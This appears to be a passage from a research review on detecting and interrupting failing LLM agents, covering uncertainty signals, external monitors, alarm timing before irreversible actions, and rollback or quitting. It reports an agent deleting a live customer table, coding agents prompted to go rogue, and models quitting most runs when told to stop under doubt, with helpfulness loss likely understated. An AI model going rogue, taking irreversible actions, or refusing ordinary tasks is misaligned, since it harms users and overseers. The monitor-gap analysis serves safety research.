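*From Sequence to Structure* proposes a method called RUPA (Relational Uncertainty Propagation for Agents), which also uses the agent's history. It links each step to earlier ones that it repeats, extends or responds to, and passes their uncertainty forward. With the default weights, the uncertainty at step $t$ is

$$R_t = U_t + 0.7\,G_t + 0.3\,m_t,$$

where $U_t$ is the step's own uncertainty, $G_t$ is a weighted average over the linked steps, including a penalty for drifting from the goal, and $m_t$ is an average over all earlier steps that gives recent ones more weight. If an agent is sure of its next action ($U_t = 0.1$) but the action depends on doubtful earlier steps ($G_t = 0.6$ and $m_t = 0.4$), the total is 0.64.

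This helps when the agent had doubts and then forgot them. It helps less in the customer-records run because the agent had little doubt to carry forward. Its uncertainty was only 0.31 when it mistook the live table for the copy.

Across three benchmarks, RUPA had the highest average AUROC for each of six open-weight models. Its averages ranged from 0.58 to 0.86 and beat the next best method by 0.01 to 0.05. In the same tests, TRACER's AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.76 on τ²-bench and from 0.42 to 0.81 on Terminal-Bench, so how well it works depends heavily on the model.

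In tests with the model MiniMax-M2.7, RUPA also did better than its rivals when it was given only the first part of a run. These tests measure early warning better than TRACER's detection times do because they include successful runs. But they measure how well a score predicts the task's outcome, not whether an alarm comes before a particular action.

In failed runs, the steps the researchers scored as riskiest were spread throughout rather than clustered near the end. This seems to conflict with *Last Step Matters*, but the analysis covered only failed runs. Risk scores may also peak in the middle of successful runs, in which case those peaks wouldn't distinguish failed runs from successful ones.

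### When the action comes before the answer

A research agent mostly reads, and its product is the final answer. If the user sees that answer only after a confidence check, an alarm at the last step is still timely, and a restart takes only time and computation.

The customer-records agent deletes the table two thirds of the way through its run and sends the emails at three quarters. At 70% of a research run, the AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.53 and 0.65. If confidence behaved the same way in the customer-records run, it would become useful only after the damage, and restarting wouldn't restore the table.

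The terminal results are more encouraging because they come from tasks where actions have lasting effects. But the AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point measures how well uncertainty predicts whether the agent will eventually fail its task. Li and colleagues didn't mark which commands were irreversible, so we can't calculate timely recall from their results.

Confidence may become more informative at the end of a research run because the agent commits to an answer there. Deleting a table is also a commitment, so the same might happen at that moment, even in the middle of a run. This would be fairly easy to test by asking the agent, just before each irreversible action, how sure it is that it has the right target. In its main prompt, *Last Step Matters* asked about the value of the next search instead.

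Even a modest uncertainty signal can help an agent choose between actions before any of them runs. In the RUPA experiments, agents proposed several actions at each step and carried out the one with the lowest uncertainty. Compared with choosing at random, this raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench from 10.5% to 21.3% with Qwen3.5-27B and from 22.5% to 27.0% with MiniMax-M2.7. The rule would still favour a mistaken deletion if the agent was confident in it.

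### Doubt about what the action will do

A more direct signal would measure uncertainty about the result of the proposed action. A world model can predict that result before the action runs, so a check that blocks risky actions could use this uncertainty even if it first rises at the deletion itself. Several systems from 2026 compute something like this, but most use it for other purposes.

In *MLE-World*, predictions of how a program would run matched the real results more often as the system's confidence rose. The system runs the program only when confidence is low, which saved 30–40% of execution time. This rule is sensible for repeatable experiments, but low confidence should stop an agent from carrying out an irreversible action such as a deletion.

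*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes WorldEvolver, a system that predicts the result of an agent's draft action and discards the prediction if confidence is low. It measures confidence by the typical probability of the tokens in the prediction. If this is below a threshold, the agent chooses its action without seeing the prediction. That protects the agent from bad predictions, but it can also hide a correct warning that a table is live. The system doesn't tell the agent that the prediction was uncertain, and it doesn't stop the action.

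A rule by Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, decides whether an agent should change its planned action on the advice of a world model. The agent makes the change only if

$$S - B - \xi > 0,$$

where $S$ is the predicted benefit, $B$ is a bound on the world model's error and $\xi$ allows for error in estimating the benefit. If the predicted benefit is 0.30 and the two allowances are 0.20 and 0.05, the change goes ahead. If $B$ rises to 0.30, it doesn't.

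The rule did much better than plain confidence on BFCL v4, a test of whether models call tools correctly. Here are the success rates with Llama-3.1-8B.

| When the agent accepts the suggested change | Success |
|---|---|
| Never | 69.1% |
| Always | 22.5% |
| When confidence is high | 35.1% |
| When a consistency test passes | 46.4% |
| When the margin is positive | 78.1% |

The confidence and consistency rules fail here, though both beat the agent alone on two other benchmarks. But when the margin isn't positive, the agent goes back to its original action. If that action is the deletion, uncertainty about the alternative lets the deletion go ahead. An agent facing an irreversible step needs a safer default, such as pausing or checking the table.

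Another way to measure uncertainty is to simulate the action several times and check whether the outcomes differ. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that this reveals uncertainty about the current state only indirectly. The outcomes may differ because the agent doesn't know the current state or because the environment is random, and a small number of simulations can miss a rare outcome. If a world model gives a 5% chance that the table is live, ten independent simulations have about a 60% chance ($0.95^{10}$) of all showing a harmless deletion, in which case the uncertainty would go undetected.

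The paper suggests asking directly about the belief behind an action. Before changing lanes, a driver can ask whether the blind spot is clear and look if unsure, instead of simulating many lane changes. For the customer-records agent, this means asking which table is open and looking it up if there is any doubt.

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) found the over-optimism that *Towards Safe World Models* warns of. An agent playing the board game Diplomacy simulated several possible moves and picked the one with the best predicted result. When the agent didn't know what the other players would do, simulating more candidate moves raised the predicted gain but not the actual gain.

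Some methods compare the agent's prediction with the real result once it arrives. In *Thesis Proposal*, Mao (2026) plans to lower an agent's confidence when a tool returns an unexpected type of result, such as an error instead of a success. The method would multiply the confidence carried over from earlier steps by the probability the agent had given to that type of result. If the agent had given an error a 10% probability and got one, that confidence would fall to a tenth of its value.

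This comes too late to prevent the action just taken, and it might not work at all for a mistaken deletion. The database would report that the deletion succeeded, as the agent expected, so the agent's confidence would stay high.

None of these studies reports how long before or after an irreversible action uncertainty about its result rises. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) comes closest to measuring lead time. It tests whether seven models can predict risk in the proposed action and, separately, in later actions from the same run, but it doesn't measure the models' uncertainty about those predictions. It also finds that giving world-model predictions a larger role in an agent's decisions doesn't steadily make the agent safer.

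## How early do separate monitors warn?

An agent that is confidently wrong may show little uncertainty until after the damage. A separate monitor, which reads the run from outside, could still detect the problem. Several groups built such monitors in 2026 and measured how early the alarms came, but they timed the alarms against different events, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The table shows when two alarms in the customer-records run came relative to three such events.

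| Event | Alarm at step 7 | Alarm at step 9 |
|---|---|---|
| End of the run (step 12) | 5 steps before | 3 steps before |
| The agent's mistake (step 3) | 4 steps after | 6 steps after |
| Deletion of the table (step 8) | 1 step before | 1 step after |

Timed against the end of the run, the alarm at step 9 gives three steps of warning, although the table is already gone.

### Predicting failure before the run ends

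In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on finished runs, using only the logs and whether each task succeeded. The runs came from τ²-bench, Terminal-Bench, SkillsBench and WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. After each step, a small neural network updates a risk score without calling a language model.

The score estimates the probability that the run will end in failure within $H$ more steps, where $H$ is the *prediction horizon*. In a run of $T$ steps, the training label for step $t$ is positive if the run failed and $T - t \le H$. With $H = 3$, only the last four steps of a failed run are positive, even if the agent made its fatal mistake at step 2. With an unlimited horizon, every step of a failed run is positive.

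The researchers set the alarm threshold much as E-valuator does, so that about 10% of successful runs should cross it. On new runs, the actual false-alarm rate was usually between 7% and 13%. Average recall across the horizons ranged from 56.1% on WebArena to 93.0% on τ²-bench.

Lead here is the share of the run that remains when the alarm comes, averaged over all failed runs. Missed failures count as zero. These are the results on τ²-bench.

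| Horizon | Recall | False-alarm rate | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 99.7% | 12.3% | 16.5% |
| 8 steps | 98.8% | 11.4% | 26.2% |
| 15 steps | 85.8% | 10.9% | 38.4% |
| Unlimited | 87.8% | 10.8% | 55.3% |

Monitors with a longer horizon gave earlier alarms but caught fewer failures on this benchmark. A monitor's lead can be longer than its horizon. On Terminal-Bench, the monitor with a three-step horizon had a lead of 22%, or about eight steps in a run of average length.

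In one failed 20-step run, an agent tried to restore picture messaging on a customer's phone. It called a tool that wasn't available, repeated repairs that didn't help and never changed the phone's network mode from 2G. The alarm came at step 13, seven steps before the agent handed the problem over unsolved.

### Why some detectors warned at the last moment

Huang and colleagues compared PrefixGuard with simpler detectors at the same nominal false-alarm rate. One of the simpler detectors used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method, to measure how far a run's action counts differed from those in successful runs. It caught every failed run on three of the four benchmarks, but it warned with only 4% to 8% of the run left, which is one or two steps in a run of average length.

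A second detector was trained on the same labels as PrefixGuard but received only the name of each tool and whether the call had worked. On Terminal-Bench, its recall was about 99% at every horizon, and its lead was under 3% at every limited horizon.

These detectors had little evidence to use early in a run. An agent repairing the wrong setting may call the same tools as one repairing the right setting, and the counts differ only after many repetitions. PrefixGuard also used the text of the actions and results, and Huang and colleagues attribute most of its advantage to learning from those fuller records. The logs of failed runs probably also end distinctively, since action counts alone identified all of them just before the end, with false alarms on at most 10% of successful runs.

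The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had not been trained for the task, to predict whether a run would fail within three steps. On SkillsBench, it ranked the sampled prefixes no better than chance. This is a somewhat unfair test of a language model's judgment, because the model had to predict when the run would end as well as whether it would fail.

With an unlimited horizon, PrefixGuard flagged failures on τ²-bench a little over a third of the way through the run on average, but it may have learned which tasks agents usually fail, the same problem that inflated other early predictions. Every task in the test data also appeared in the training data, and the Terminal-Bench portion contained about 34,000 runs of 89 tasks. A model that averaged the words seen so far and ignored their order did as well or better at long horizons, which fits that explanation. Huang and colleagues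 haven't tested the monitor on unseen tasks or agents.

### Lead before termination and lead before harm

The end of a run is a sensible reference point when failure mainly wastes work. In the phone repair, stopping at step 13 would have saved seven useless steps. But an irreversible action can happen at any time, so the end of the run is a poor reference point for it.

A late alarm looks earlier when the agent keeps running for longer after the damage. If the customer-records agent had repeated its last lookup 20 more times, the run would have lasted 32 steps and the lead of the alarm at step 9 would have risen from 25% to 72%, but the table would still have been lost.

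PrefixGuard also scores a step only after the result has come back, so it can't block the action it is scoring.

The labels also cause difficulty because they record whether a task failed, not whether the agent broke a rule. Huang and colleagues separately checked 265 successful customer-service runs against five rules, such as one requiring that an order's status still allow the requested change. They found violations in 21 runs, and in five of these the software had never rejected the agent's request. A warning about any of these violations would have counted as a false alarm.

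### How much of a run reveals the failure?

In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for the turns in failed runs that were most relevant to the failure. Three language models read each complete run and rated the relevance of every turn from 1 to 5. The table counts a turn as highly relevant if its average rating was at least 4.

| Type of interaction | Highly relevant turns | Average position of the first one |
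|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 4.7% | 73% of the way through |
| Appointment booking | 5.4% | 84% |
| Persuading someone to donate | 9.0% | 59% |
| Using apps through code (AppWorld) | 11.3% | 63% |
| Household tasks in text (ALFWorld) | 9.5% | 69% |

Human annotators found the same pattern in a sample of 50 runs. However, all the raters knew how each run ended, and they may have rated a late turn that made the failure obvious higher than the early mistake that caused it. In *Failure as a Process*, the first visible sign typically came well after the decisive error.

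Because evidence is scarce, it is hard to train a monitor from outcomes alone. The usual method labels every prefix of a failed run "failure", even the opening greeting. Baidya and colleagues added a second model that learns which turns contribute to the outcome, and combined the two predictions. The usual method tended to raise alarms early but was less accurate. In customer support, its best accuracy was 70%, compared with 81% for the combined predictor under the same simple threshold rule.

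### Trading accuracy against earliness

A monitor that waits sees more evidence but leaves less time to respond. Baidya and colleagues let the user choose the balance with a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Their monitor learns when to stop waiting by maximizing the average of

$$\alpha R_{\text{accuracy}} - (1 - \alpha)\, C_{\text{delay}},$$

where $R_{\text{accuracy}}$ rewards a correct prediction and $C_{\text{delay}}$ grows with each step of waiting.

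In an invented example, the monitor can decide 30% of the way through a run and be right 70% of the time, or wait until 80% and be right 90% of the time. Its score is $\alpha$ times the chance of being right, minus $(1 - \alpha)$ times the share of the run that has passed. With $\alpha = 0.5$, deciding early scores 0.20 and waiting scores 0.05, so the monitor decides early. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the scores are 0.60 and 0.73, so it waits. The choice changes at about $\alpha = 0.71$.

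The researchers trained one policy that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so a user can change the balance without training a new monitor. On all five datasets, the policy offered a better overall range of trade-offs than the existing methods they tested, including three frontier language models that estimated the chance of failure at every turn.

The monitor was also much faster, taking between 34 and 112 milliseconds per decision, while GPT-5.2 took about three to four seconds. That can matter more than a small gain in accuracy if the agent keeps working while the monitor decides. At ten actions per second, and some deletions run faster than that, an agent takes 30 actions during a three-second decision.

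The delay cost doesn't account for when an irreversible action happens. If an agent deletes a table 40% of the way through a run, waiting from 35% to 45% adds no more to this cost than waiting from 75% to 85%. A lower $\alpha$ makes all alarms earlier, including those on runs where waiting would have been safe. A user who knows which actions are irreversible could instead let the monitor wait during harmless steps and require it to decide whether to raise an alarm before each irreversible one.

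### Alarms timed from the mistake

StepShield times alerts from the first step at which a coding agent goes rogue. Its early intervention rate is the share of detected rogue runs with an alert inside a set window, which here ends three steps after that first step. Multiplying the rate by recall gives the share of all rogue runs, including those the monitor missed, with an alert inside the window.

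| Detector | Recall | Early, among detected runs | Early, among all rogue runs | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 code patterns | 86% | 23% | 20% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95% | 89% | 85% | 6% |
| o4-mini | 88% | 97% | 85% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 93% | 93% | 86% | 6% |

The code patterns, whose timing was no better than chance, raised their alerts five steps before the violation on average.

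GPT-4.1-mini's median alert came at the first rogue step. In this test the detectors judged each proposed action before it ran, so a blocking check with the same timing could usually have stopped the violation. An alert one to three steps later scores the same but might come after the damage.

The good results in the table come from only 108 rogue and 108 clean runs. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, GPT-4.1-mini's recall fell to 62%, its early intervention rate fell to 0.59, and its false-alarm rate rose to 36%. Felicia and colleagues explain that the clean runs in the larger set were unusually hard for a language model to recognize as clean. That could account for the extra false alarms, but not for why the model missed a larger share of the rogue runs.

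Language models also wrote all of the runs, with instructions to go rogue at a particular step. On the larger set, the early intervention rate fell from 0.71 in short runs to 0.47 in longer ones. These rates may not hold for real agents, whose runs can be much longer than StepShield's maximum of 20 steps.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, measure the timing of alarms relative to the decisive error. Their monitor is a small language model that reads a run by several cooperating agents. After each turn, it either lets the run continue or raises an alarm and identifies the step and agent at fault.

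The model was trained in two stages. First, it compared pairs of prefixes that differed by one turn. It should continue if the prefix ended just before the decisive error and raise an alarm if the prefix ended just after it. Then it practiced on runs and received more reward the closer the step it named was to the labeled one.

On new runs from the same collection, AgentForesight identified the exact step of the labeled error in 59.5% of failures and raised false alarms on 2.4% of safe runs. The strongest general model tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, identified the exact step in 54.0% of failures but raised false alarms on 43.2% of safe runs. Among the failures each detected, AgentForesight's alarms were an average of 0.59 steps from the labeled error, compared with 1.77 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

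That distance measures how accurately the alarm locates the faulty step, not how early it warns. It counts one step too early the same as one step too late, and the alarm can point to any step up to the current one. An alarm at step 9 that correctly identifies step 3 as the mistake therefore has a distance of zero, although the agent has had six more steps to do damage. The alarm also comes after the faulty turn, so it can stop the next turn but not the mistake.

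The low false-alarm rate is probably optimistic too. Zhang and colleagues kept a successful run as "safe" only if it had no invalid tool calls and no turns that strayed from the task. Ordinary successful runs are messier, and most of the ones in *Failure as a Process* included a recovery from an error. A monitor trained to flag errors immediately would presumably interrupt many of these runs.

### How long does a failure take to show?

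Some failures end the run before a monitor can gather enough evidence. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, measured this by injecting failures into runs at known steps, such as by making an agent loop or lose track of its goal. The monitor, trained only on healthy runs, predicts the next step and measures how much the actual step differs.

A single odd step may mean nothing, so the monitor accumulates small surprises:

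$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + z_t - \kappa).$$

Here $z_t$ is the surprise at step $t$, and the allowance $\kappa$ lets the total fall back to zero when the run looks normal. Suppose the allowance is 0.5 and the alarm sounds when the total passes 2. If a failure produces a surprise of 1 at every step, the total rises by 0.5 per step and passes 2 at the fifth. If the failure ends the run after three steps, the total reaches only 1.5 and the alarm never sounds.

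Dubey compared this monitor with a simpler one that measures only how unusual the current step is. When three or fewer steps remained after the failure began, the accumulating monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher. With nine or more steps left, the difference was 40 points.

The monitor detected 57% of failures in runs by a Qwen model and 38% in runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the Qwen runs typically continued for eight steps after the failure began and the Gemini runs for only four. Among failures with similar time left in the run, the rates were close, at 56% and 53%.

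The same limit appeared when Dubey applied the monitor to the AgentForesight runs. Its AUROC was 0.745, but it detected only 4.8% of failures at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Of the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the error, and neither monitor detected any of these failures. Only 6.9% continued for nine or more steps after the error, and the accumulating monitor detected about half of those.

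High recall or a good AUROC is therefore weak evidence of an early warning. The PCA detector caught every failure, but only just before the run ended. The code patterns fired at arbitrary moments, and Dubey's monitor ranked runs fairly well but rarely raised an alarm. The live monitor in *Failure as a Process* is another example, with a median lead of zero. The studies broadly agree that predictions become more reliable later in a run, but they disagree about how much a monitor can predict near the start.

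Dubey also found that removing the token probabilities from the monitor's input left its AUROC unchanged on the four datasets that included them, so the agent's uncertainty added nothing to the rest of the record. When the monitor was calibrated on one model's healthy runs and used on another model, it was close to useless, with an AUROC of 0.527 and false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the second model raised the AUROC to 0.885.

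Injected failures may also be easier to detect than natural ones. Of 30 runs without injected failures, 11 failed, mostly because the agent stopped without giving an answer. The monitors were no better than chance at ranking these failed runs as riskier than the successful ones.

### Rolling back and trying again

Dubey then used simple programs to check the agent's work. One recalculated the total in the agent's answer from the tools' results, and another checked whether the agent had made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures with no false alarms on 63 successful runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 17%. On 120 later runs, the same programs caught 93% of failures, again without false alarms.

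The programs do this once there is a final answer to check, which is early enough if nobody has used the answer yet. They work only on tasks where someone can specify the required calls and the correct arithmetic in advance.

In 55 runs with wrong answers, Dubey restored the conversation to the last step where the agent had gathered facts and let the agent continue. The agent's instructions varied between trials.

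| What the agent received after the rollback | Runs repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing new, just another attempt | 16% |
| The name of the check that failed | 45% |
| A general instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The finding, including the values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

A second attempt succeeds by luck 16% of the time. Naming the failed check led to success much more often, and this is the only difference that remains statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Across all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73%.

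Giving the agent more information didn't help. Messages that included values led to no more repaired runs than messages that only named the check, even though nearly half of those with values contained the correct total. The agent apparently needed only a reason to look again at a particular part of its work.

The programs triggered these repairs, so the 45% isn't evidence that the statistical monitor's earlier alarms lead to repairs. Dubey tested those alarms separately on 25 live runs with injected failures. Retrying fixed 4 of the 5 runs in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but none of the others. When a tool was broken, the agent got the same bad result again.

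This kind of rollback restores only the conversation. If the customer-records agent went back to step 7 after deleting the table, its record of the run would no longer include the deletion, and it might act as if the table still existed.

### Predicting failure from the first round

All of these monitors read what the agent writes and does. A monitor with access to the model can also read its activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to make a prediction from those numbers.

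*Doomed from the Start* (2026) uses probes to abandon runs that are likely to fail. It found that activations predicted eventual failure earlier than the agent's behaviour could with similar accuracy, and Dubey says these predictions start from the first round. A cascade of probes, which can end a run at any of several points, saved up to 60.2% of tokens with overall recall set at 90%. It beat the best single check in all 24 configurations.

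Recall probably means something different here than in the other studies. The cascade abandons almost no runs when the evidence is weak, which makes sense if 90% recall means that it must let 90% of successful runs finish. If it meant catching 90% of failures, the cascade would have to abandon nearly every run when the evidence is weak.

*Doomed from the Start* measures saved computation, not time before harm. A first-round prediction comes before most mistakes, so it may partly reflect how difficult the task is for the model. Such a prediction helps in deciding whether to continue a run, but it doesn't identify the step at which to intervene. Most companies that use closed models can't use the method because they can't see the activations.

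### Warning before an irreversible action

In this group, only *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) comes close to measuring how early a monitor warns before an irreversible action. It counts the steps from its monitor's alarm to a safety violation. A violation requires that the agent has accessed sensitive data, used a network tool and taken an action that nobody can undo. A typical violation is emailing a confidential file to an outsider. StepSafe reports how often monitors intervened in time to prevent harm, but not how early they did so on average.

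SafetyDrift tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its latest action is reversible. Fixed rules turn these into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. Dhodapkar and Pishori used past runs to estimate how often agents move from each level to every other level in one step.

Those estimates give the chance of a violation within any number of steps. An agent at the mild level has a 13% chance of a violation at the next step, a 74% chance of staying at mild and a 13% chance of moving to elevated, where the chance of a violation is 7% per step. Its chance of a violation within two steps is therefore

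$$0.13 + 0.74 \times 0.13 + 0.13 \times 0.07 \approx 0.24.$$

The chance within five steps is 46%. The monitor raises an alarm when this chance crosses a threshold, using separate estimates for each type of task. It updates the risk level when the agent proposes an action, so it can block the action.

The test had 72 runs, of which 38 contained a violation. The monitor caught 94.7% of the violations and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe runs. Its warnings came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation, and most came between two and seven steps before, so a response that took two steps would usually have been in time. A language model that judged each action separately caught 52.6% of the violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of the safe runs.

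But the type of task alone may explain these results. In the full dataset, all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with only 6 of the 157 system-administration and debugging runs. If the test set had the same mix, it contained about 20 communication runs, all with violations, and 20 data-handling runs, 16 with violations. Flagging all of these runs would catch 36 of the 38 violations and raise false alarms on 4 of the 34 safe runs, which are exactly the monitor's rates of 94.7% and 11.8%. Raising each alarm at the first step of the run would also give a longer lead than the monitor's.

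Some of the recorded violations may not be real, because the rules identify them from the tools the agent used without checking what it sent. An agent that read a customer file and then emailed a harmless summary would count as having leaked data. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the number of violations in communication tasks. The 3.7 steps are therefore the lead before an irreversible action that may or may not have been harmful.

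For these tasks, a company could get much of the same protection by holding every external email until someone has checked its contents. That check would need no advance warning, and the reviewer could tell a leaked customer file from a harmless summary.

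## Does an early warning prevent the harm?

Even a timely alarm may not prevent a deletion. Suppose the alarm at step 7 of the customer-records run pauses the agent and prompts it to reconsider. The agent still mistakes the live table for the copy, so it may find nothing wrong and delete the table one step later. A timely alarm prevents harm only if the response to it works, and responding to a false alarm can ruin a run that was going well.

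Restarting coding runs partway through raised success rates, but the researchers chose the restart points using measurements that no live alarm could make. Retrying research questions and rolling back wrong answers also helped, but only after the agent had finished.

### An accurate critic that made agents worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested live warnings. They trained a small language model, the critic, to predict from the run so far whether an agent would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on tasks it hadn't seen. They then let the critic interrupt agents answering HotpotQA questions. When the predicted chance of failure passed 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per run.

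| Agent | Success without the critic | Undo and retry | Warning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |

The critic helped none of the three agents and cost MiniMax-M2.1 at least 26 percentage points.

The earliest alarms caused the harm, even though an alarm at the first step would look ideal if judged only by lead time. In every run that the critic spoiled, the agent would otherwise have answered correctly within its first two steps. When asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, for example, the agent had the answer immediately, but the critic interrupted it, and it started a search instead. The critic then interrupted the search too, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax, the share of runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

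A critic that never raised a false alarm couldn't spoil a successful run, so Vasudev and colleagues seem only half right to conclude that the critic's accuracy matters less than how well an agent copes with interruptions. In one set of 100 Qwen runs, the critic interrupted 78 at least three times. The agent solved 58 of the 100 tasks when left alone, so at least 36 of those 58 were interrupted three or more times. The agent succeeded in 51% of runs with the critic and 49% with equally frequent random interruptions. The critic's AUROC of 0.94 came from only 21 test tasks, so it may partly reflect which tasks were hard.

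They are right that good prediction isn't enough. When they counted only interruptions of runs that would have failed, success rose by 4 to 8 percentage points. The interruptions repaired between 11% and 18% of the failures, so even perfect alarms would have left most of them unrepaired.

### How often must the agent fail?

Vasudev and colleagues ran the same tasks with the critic on and off and compared the results. Let $p$ be the share of runs that fail without the critic, $r$ the share of those failures that it turns into successes, and $d$ the share of successes that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is

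$$pr - (1-p)d.$$

This is positive when $p(r + d) > d$, so intervening helps only if

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

If the critic rescues failures and spoils successes at the same rate, it is worth using only if the agent fails more than half the time.

They tried this rule on a pilot of 50 household tasks in ALFWorld, where Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time. Intervening recovered about 12% of the failures and disrupted about 56% of the successes, so it should raise the success rate when the failure rate is above 0.56/0.68, or about 82%. The failure rate was above that threshold, and intervening raised success by 4.7 points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best version raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

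The 56% is a rough estimate because the agent rarely succeeded. The published percentages are consistent with 150 runs and 16 successes, nine of which were disrupted. With so few successes, the true disruption rate could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 77%, which would put the threshold between about 73% and 87%.

The formula has no separate term for timing, but an irreversible action needs one. The following extension is not in the paper, and its numbers are invented. Let $p$ now be the share of runs that end in harm without an alarm. A late alarm recovers nothing, so

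$$r = \text{timely recall} \times \text{recovery rate after a timely alarm}.$$

In the earlier example of 100 harmful runs, 75 had an alarm at some point, but only 40 had one in time. If the response took two steps, that number fell to 28. Suppose that half of the timely alarms lead to a recovery and that alarms disrupt 5% of the healthy runs.

| Recall used in the formula | $r$ | Threshold for $p$ |
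|---|---|---|
| Timely recall, immediate response (40%) | 20% | 20% |
| Timely recall, two-step response (28%) | 14% | 26% |
| Total recall, including late alarms (75%) | 37.5% | 12% |

The last row shows a mistake that could easily mislead a company. If 15% of its runs are harmful, the alarm appears to improve results by 1.4 points when judged by total recall. But with timely recall and an immediate response, it makes them about 1.3 points worse.

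### Whether, where and how to steer

In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested four less drastic responses. The agent could reflect on its progress, receive a critique, follow a stronger model's choice of next action, or get advice based on past failures. They took 1,864 finished runs by two open-weight agents, replayed each run to every step before the last, and tried each of the four responses there. Letting the agent continue to the end from these points produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

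On AppWorld, uncertainty over a whole run identified failures with an AUROC of up to 0.73, but uncertainty poorly predicted where steering would help. The best single signal was the model's own estimate of whether its step was correct. Within a failed run, its ranking of the steps typically had a correlation of only 0.15 with their ranking by how much steering improved the result. Signals that detected failures better were, if anything, slightly worse at locating the steps where steering helped.

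Finding the mistake didn't reveal the best step for intervening either. A model that judged the finished runs usually placed the first error in the last third of a recoverable run, but steering helped most around the middle. This may be because labels made in hindsight often come late, as Shen and colleagues found. The best step also depended on the type of intervention. A step where a critique helped was often a poor place for advice from a stronger model.

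Steering successful AppWorld runs at a random step lowered their completion rate by up to 14 percentage points with Gemma-4-31B and 32 with Qwen3.6-35B. Some of the drop may be due to chance, since an agent that repeats part of a successful run can fail even without steering.

The researchers trained a monitor on the measured outcomes. It uses 14 uncertainty signals to estimate how much steering would help at each step, and acts only if the estimate passes a threshold. To limit the harm, they set the threshold so that the monitor should interrupt no more than a chosen share of successful runs, between 5% and 30%. These are the results from live runs.

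| Benchmark and agent | Without steering | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0% | 73.6% |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5% | 66.6% |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5% | 82.6% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5% | 71.1% |

By comparison, steering every AppWorld run once cost Qwen 9.9 points.

Li and colleagues also subtracted the change produced by rerunning the agent from the same step without a message. Qwen's gain on AppWorld disappeared, but the other three gains in the table remained at about 5 to 16 points. So uncertainty can trigger useful interventions, at least when researchers have measured thousands of outcomes for the same agent and benchmark. But the gains are in completed tasks, and the study didn't measure whether steering prevented irreversible harm.

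### Helping the agent or letting it quit

Some failing runs need help, and others are better abandoned. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, replayed ALFWorld runs to a chosen step and compared continuing, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. When the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing the task over was best in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%. These two groups had similar risk scores, so no threshold on the score could separate them.

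They also trained a controller on the outcomes of the different actions instead of on failure alone. On 300 new tasks, it handed 35% of the runs to the helper, GPT-5.4, and 45% of all runs succeeded. A controller triggered by predicted failure handed over more runs (48%), but fewer succeeded (37%).

Quitting is simpler because it needs no helper. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested it with 12 models in ToolEmu, where a language model simulates the tools. The 144 scenarios have harmless but incomplete instructions. In one, a user asks an agent to withdraw all their bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. The standard agent assumed the first was correct and sent the money. An agent told to quit when it couldn't rule out harm stopped and asked which address to use.

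Across all 12 models, those instructions raised safety by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Merely telling agents that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. The effect varied widely between models.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Runs it quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
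| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The small measured loss of helpfulness probably understates the real loss. Claude 4 Sonnet quit almost three quarters of its runs, yet its helpfulness score hardly fell, partly because the scoring rules give credit for a clear explanation of why the agent can't continue. The researchers also chose scenarios with hidden risks, so the study doesn't show how often the same instructions would stop an ordinary, safe task.

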